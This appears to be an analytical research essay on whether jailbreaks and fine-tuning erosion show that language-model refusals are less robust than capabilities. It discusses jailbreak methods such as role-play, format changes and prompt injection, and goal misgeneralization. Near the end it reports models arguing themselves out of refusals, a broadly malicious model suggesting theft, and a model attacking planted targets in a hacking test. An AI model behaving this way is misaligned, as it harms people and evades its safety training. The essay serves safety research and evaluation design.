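Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, put refusals and several skills through the same disturbance at different strengths. They fine-tuned models on harmless instructions and answers from a dataset called Alpaca, then measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests. These are their results for the standard Llama 3.1 8B:

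| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe reply | 93.8% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% | 70.4% | 55.4% |

After 100 examples, safety had lost 3.8 in log-odds, while MMLU had lost only 0.7 after correcting for guessing. After 5,000 examples, the losses were almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.5, because safety had stopped falling while MMLU had dropped nearly to the 25% that guessing would give. ARC-Easy held up better. Some of the replies counted as safe at that stage may have been nonsense rather than refusals, because the figures don't separate the two. A tester who tried only 100 examples could have reported a large gap between safety and MMLU, while one who tried only 5,000 could have reported almost none.

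The strength of the disturbance also depends on the training method. With LoRA, which limits how much training can change a model, 100 examples lowered unsafe replies from 6.2% to 2.4% and barely changed the MMLU score. After 5,000 examples, unsafe replies reached 44.8%, while the MMLU score was still 65.3%. This is stronger evidence of an asymmetry between safety and capability than the full fine-tuning result, because the model remained almost as capable.

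Guo and colleagues also compared refusals with specially trained skills, which is close to the control in Step 2. They fine-tuned models on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on questions about news articles. Training on another 100 harmless examples then lowered Llama's SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4%. In Llama versions with extra safety training, the share of unsafe replies rose from zero to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

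However, most of these skills were not new. Llama had scored 92.6% on SciQ before the special training, which slightly lowered its score. The clearest case of new learning was Qwen2.5 on the news questions. Training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the harmless examples then lowered it to 37.9, so it kept about four fifths of the gain. In contrast, the versions of Qwen2.5 with extra safety training went from no unsafe replies to around 70%. This supports the claim that refusals are unusually fragile, but it is a single case with a small gain.

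The harmless examples also bias the comparison, because they show the model answering every request. They contain no boxed answers either, so they would similarly push a model that had learned to box its answers to stop. A blue arm would have shown how much of the loss came from 100 demonstrations of ignoring a trained rule.

de la Fuente and Conmy also tested how well an alignment behavior survives later training. They used a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct in simulated scenarios, and trained it further on harmless examples. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement in its conduct, while its accuracy on very hard science questions rose. This looks like a strong asymmetry, but the alignment training had itself lowered that accuracy. Both changes moved the model back toward its original state, as one would expect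 if later training undoes whatever the model learned most recently.

A second version, first trained on documents about the intended values, lost only 39% of the improvement. Each figure comes from one run. The results suggest that the training method affects how long a behavior lasts, so a comparison between behaviors has to use the same training method for each.

*CapTrack* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviors and measures how each one changes after further training, relative to its starting level. That breadth would help a tester avoid choosing an unusually robust or fragile skill to represent capability, but the tester would still have to match the starting rates.

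### Two objections

Refusing maths after the word "red" isn't really safety behavior, and it may be easier to break than real safety behavior. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so that the model opens with a refusal but would comply if the reply began differently. Training on a few thousand examples of refusing maths could easily produce refusals that are shallow in this way.

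Real safety training often has the same weakness, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way. When Guo and colleagues made damaged Llama models begin their replies with an apology, unsafe replies fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Developers of leading models probably train refusals much more thoroughly, so the best way to answer the objection is to apply each disturbance to the model's refusals of harmful requests as well as to its red problems. If the real refusals survive better at every strength, *d* exaggerates the weakness of safety. Harmful requests would bring back the difficulty of judging replies, but the tester could choose ones that clearly break the rules, as Zaremba and colleagues did with OpenAI's specification.

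The other objection is that no attack suits both behaviors equally well. A moving story might persuade a model to drop a refusal but is an odd way to make it add wrongly, and the reverse is true of a false calculation. Forty revisions are also probably more effective against refusals, because people have published so many jailbreaks. Testers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by using several attackers and reporting *d* for each.

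Even untargeted changes may not be neutral. Language models learn to answer almost every question they receive, so a model that forgets what either "red" or "green" means will solve the problem, which counts as a failure for red but a success for green. Boxing the answer doesn't fully control for this, because the model still answers the question. A better blue rule might be to translate the problem into French without solving it. Translation is harmless, but like refusal it has to replace the model's usual answer. If translations disappeared as quickly as refusals, the likely cause would be the model's general tendency to answer questions.

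## What a difference in robustness would show

Suppose testers run experiments like the one with colored maths problems and find that refusals fall faster than both maths performance and compliance with a matched harmless rule. Some people would conclude that the models never learned to care about harm, and others only that refusals need more training. The result would also not show how dangerous the models are, since that depends on more than how safety compares with maths.

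### The argument from jailbreaks to bad aims

The February 2026 LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes the most direct case that jailbreaks reveal bad aims. It responds to people like Millidge, who expect capable models to learn human values fairly easily from ordinary text.

The post considers only clear cases, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. Nobody who rated answers during training would have rewarded such a recipe, so the training objective was right in these cases. The model was trained on enough text to recognize that people disapprove of this kind of help, and it seems to recognize this even while helping. AI companies also have strong reasons to fix the problem. Yet simple tricks, such as changing the language or format of a request, still work. The post concludes that models learned a narrower substitute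 for the rule "don't help people cause serious harm", one that gives the same answers on the training examples. This is a form of inner misalignment, in which training rewards the right objective but the model learns a different one.

Some research supports the premise that models recognize harm while complying. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) examined models' internal activity at two points in a prompt. At the end of the request, the activity mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to comply. At the end of the prompt, after some fixed formatting, it mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell but the harm signal stayed high. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

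But a model can recognize that a request is harmful without judging that it would be wrong to help. A pharmacist knows that a question about lethal doses is dangerous and may still answer it for a doctor. This matters for the main reply in the post's comments, that many jailbreaks deceive the model about the facts. The attacker tells a story in which helping would be right, and the model accepts it. On this view, the model's values are fine, and the jailbreak exposes a weakness in judging evidence, which is a capability.

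Another commenter objected that most jailbreaks don't work by making the model believe something false, and that many are strings of gibberish. Neither commenter gave figures. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harm signal provides some indirect evidence. It caught 75% of the persuasive prompts in their test of Qwen2, so most of those prompts had not made the request look harmless to the model. They could still have convinced it that there was a good reason to help.

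A different reply is that a language model can write as many characters, and the helpful assistant is only one of them. Some jailbreaks get the model to play a character without scruples. The assistant's values may then be intact, but a different character is answering. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites research showing that role-play weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which fits this account.

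Andreoletti, who defended the post in the comments, answered that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Even if the assistant behaves well, developers still have to make it the character that nearly always responds. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence that this is hard, but only weak evidence that the assistant itself has bad values. The commenter who raised the point about characters largely agreed about the first part. Andreoletti's reading of the evidence seems fair, though it is weaker than the claim in the post's title.

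Finally, being fooled is different from having bad aims. Another post, *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, argues that jailbreaks are a form of misuse, and that con artists regularly trick people into acting against their values too. One reply was that we would call a person unethical if they let someone talk them into murder while fully aware that it was wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on what the model was aware of, which the harm signal only partly shows.

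The mere existence of a jailbreak is weak evidence for any of these accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skilled attackers can jailbreak 99% of models that learned a narrow stand-in and 95% of models that learned the right rule but are gullible. Finding a jailbreak then multiplies the odds in favor of the stand-in by only 1.04. The real figures are unknown but probably both high. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

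We learn even less from very powerful attacks, because almost any model would fail against them, whatever its aims. According to a comment on *eliciting bad contexts*, for example, someone who can set a model's internal representation of a single word can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. The post's best evidence is jailbreaks that are simple changes of language or format and contain no false story, because gullibility doesn't explain them well.

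### Competent failure

The worry about generalization is that a system will skillfully pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway, still avoiding the obstacles. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

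*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) contrasts this with an ordinary loss of capability. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it, losing points with every mistake and scoring worse than if it had stood still.

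To find failures like the second one in a language model, a tester has to look for inputs on which safety fails while capability holds. Separate averages for safety and capability can't reveal how many there are. In these invented cases, a tester gives a model 100 tasks that test both:

| | Safety fails | Capability fails | Safety fails but capability holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail on the same tasks | 30 | 30 | 0 |
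| They fail on different tasks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| They fail on different tasks, and capability fails more often | 30 | 60 | 30 |

In the last case capability looks much less robust than safety, yet every safety failure is a competent one. In general, if safety fails on a share *s* of the tasks and capability on a share *c*, the share *J* of competent safety failures must satisfy

max(0, *s* − *c*) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*s*, 1 − *c*)

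If safety fails on 60% of the tasks and capability on 20%, at least 40% of the tasks are competent safety failures. So a large gap in favor of capability implies that competent failures occur, provided that both rates come from the same tasks. Competent failures can also occur when the rates are equal.

A tester can measure *J* directly by checking the quality of the answers a model gives when it should have refused. Nikolić and colleagues did this by scoring only the maths problems on which refusal had failed. Accuracy fell to about 8% under the most damaging attack, so few of the answers given when refusal failed were competent.

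Stronger models seem to keep more of their skill when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. The benchmarks measured scientific skill rather than compliance with harmful requests, so the results suggest that *J* is growing as a share of safety failures but don't measure that share.

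Shah and colleagues count a competent failure as goal misgeneralization only if the behavior also fits some goal other than the intended one. They discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, as a possible case. Its training may have consisted mostly of harmless questions, on which "give an informative answer" works as well as the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so training may have rewarded harmful answers. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case undecided. The same doubt applies to any jailbreak where it is unclear what the training rewarded.

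*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice, partly because a system with the wrong goal may also perform badly. One way to distinguish them is to name the suspected goal and test whether the system behaves as if it had that goal. Langosco and colleagues did this by checking whether their agent was moving right or moving toward a wall. If a language model has learned to refuse requests that look like its training examples, it should refuse harmless requests that look like them and comply with harmful ones in unfamiliar formats. A model that is only gullible should fail mainly when someone lies to it.

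### Other explanations for a gap

Developers may have trained skills more broadly than refusals. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point out that models first learn from an enormous variety of text, while safety training covers much less. A model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training never included. This explanation is compatible with the LessWrong argument, since a model would learn a narrow stand-in through narrow training. But it also suggests the problem may be easy to reduce. In the coin game, putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

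Evidence from the UK institute also suggests that a developer's effort matters a lot. Davies reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, which its developer had worked hard to prevent, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If safety were fragile for some general reason, a thirtyfold difference within one model would be hard to explain. However, some of the difference may come from separate programs that screen the conversation, which don't change what the model itself has learned.

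The talk also reports that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against the hope that models will become robust just by getting smarter, but it doesn't show whether equal effort would make refusals as robust as maths ability.

Vague rules can also produce a gap in robustness, as they partly did in OpenAI's comparison of maths with harmful requests. Vagueness can affect training as well as testing. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about harmful questions, with some preferring the harmful answer. A model trained on such ratings would have learned an inconsistent rule, a problem that maths answer keys rarely cause.

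More people search for jailbreaks than for ways to make models fail at maths, and they share what they find. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes because they already knew of a public attack that worked, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. A commenter on the LessWrong post observes that a carefully tuned jailbreak often works much less well after paraphrasing. This suggests attackers are partly finding lucky wordings, and someone who searched as hard might find them for maths too.

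The remaining explanation is that refusing competes with other things the model has learned to do. Wei and colleagues designed attacks in which refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction. When they reversed the instructions in one of these attacks, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to the test requests. The attack therefore worked because of the content of the instructions, not because extra text had confused the model.

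In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that most jailbreaks exploit conflicts of this kind. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker creates a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. People can stop and think about which norm matters more in the situation. Millière holds that models have only shallow habits of responding, and that this is still true of newer models that reason before answering.

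A refusal conflicts with what the user asks for, while a correct answer to a maths problem normally satisfies the user. A tester could create a similar conflict in maths by having the user insist on a wrong answer. If accuracy then fell as fast as the refusal rate does, the weakness would lie in how models handle conflicting demands in general. If the refusal rate still fell faster, conflict alone would not explain the gap.

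Matching the attackers and the training should remove any gap caused by unequal search or effort, and clear rules should remove any gap caused by vagueness. A gap caused by competition would probably remain in a fair experiment, because refusing always conflicts with what the user asked for. It would be a real weakness of safety behavior, and Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't fix it. But it would show that models give refusal too little priority, not that they have a harmful goal of their own.

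### Why equal robustness would not be reassuring

Imagine a model that gets 1% of sums wrong and gives working instructions for 1% of weapon requests. Its safety and capability are equally reliable, but the user can check a sum, while a single set of weapon instructions could help kill many people. The expected harm from either kind of failure is roughly

number of attempts × failure rate × harm per failure

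This formula does not compare safety with capability. A model can be too dangerous to release even if its refusals are more robust than its maths. Conversely, the agent that ran past the coin harmed nobody, but its behaviour is good evidence that skill can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not.

Real attackers also choose their targets, which makes average robustness a poor guide to risk. An attacker who will accept any harmful output will pick a topic whose safeguards take ten minutes to break, however well the developer has protected the others. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon has to spend the five hours it takes to break the safeguards on that topic. Concentrating protection on the most dangerous topics can therefore reduce risk a lot while hardly changing the average.

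Making capability more robust can increase risk. *2-D Robustness* (2019) argues that we might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans ahead using a model of the world and a flawed measure of success. A better model of the world would make the system less likely to fail through incompetence, but better at pursuing the wrong goal. Similarly, if a jailbroken chatbot gives more accurate instructions for causing harm, it becomes more dangerous even if it refuses as often as before.

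### Failures without an attacker

In a jailbreak, the model may competently do the wrong thing, but the harmful aim comes from the user. The argument about generalization is mainly about systems that would do the wrong thing without anyone asking. Evidence from attacks is relevant to that argument only if the same weakness also causes failures in ordinary use.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that after harmless training in maths or coding, models that reason before answering sometimes argued themselves out of refusing harmful requests. One of their strategies was to assume, without being told, that the user had innocent reasons for asking. Attackers invent similar reasons, but here the model supplied them itself. This shows that refusals can fail without a trick from the user. It doesn't show that the models would start causing harm unprompted, because the user still had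 to make a harmful request.

Changes in training can also affect behavior more widely. In an interview published by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes models that became broadly malicious after small changes to their training data. One model suggested that users try stealing cargo from ships. A jailbreak test doesn't measure the chance of such seriously misaligned behavior. Evans points out that even a one-in-1,000 chance would affect many people if a billion use a chatbot each month.

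OpenAI's hacking test is closer to what the argument about generalization describes, because the test offered a shortcut but Sol chose to take it, often attacking the planted targets. Astra never attacked them, and it also resisted prompt injections better than Sol did. The two kinds of robustness may improve together, but two models are far too few to show this, and OpenAI may have trained Astra separately for each. A better study would test many models for both kinds of robustness and check whether models that resist attackers better also behave better when there is no attacker. It would need to account for how much training each model received against each kind of failure.
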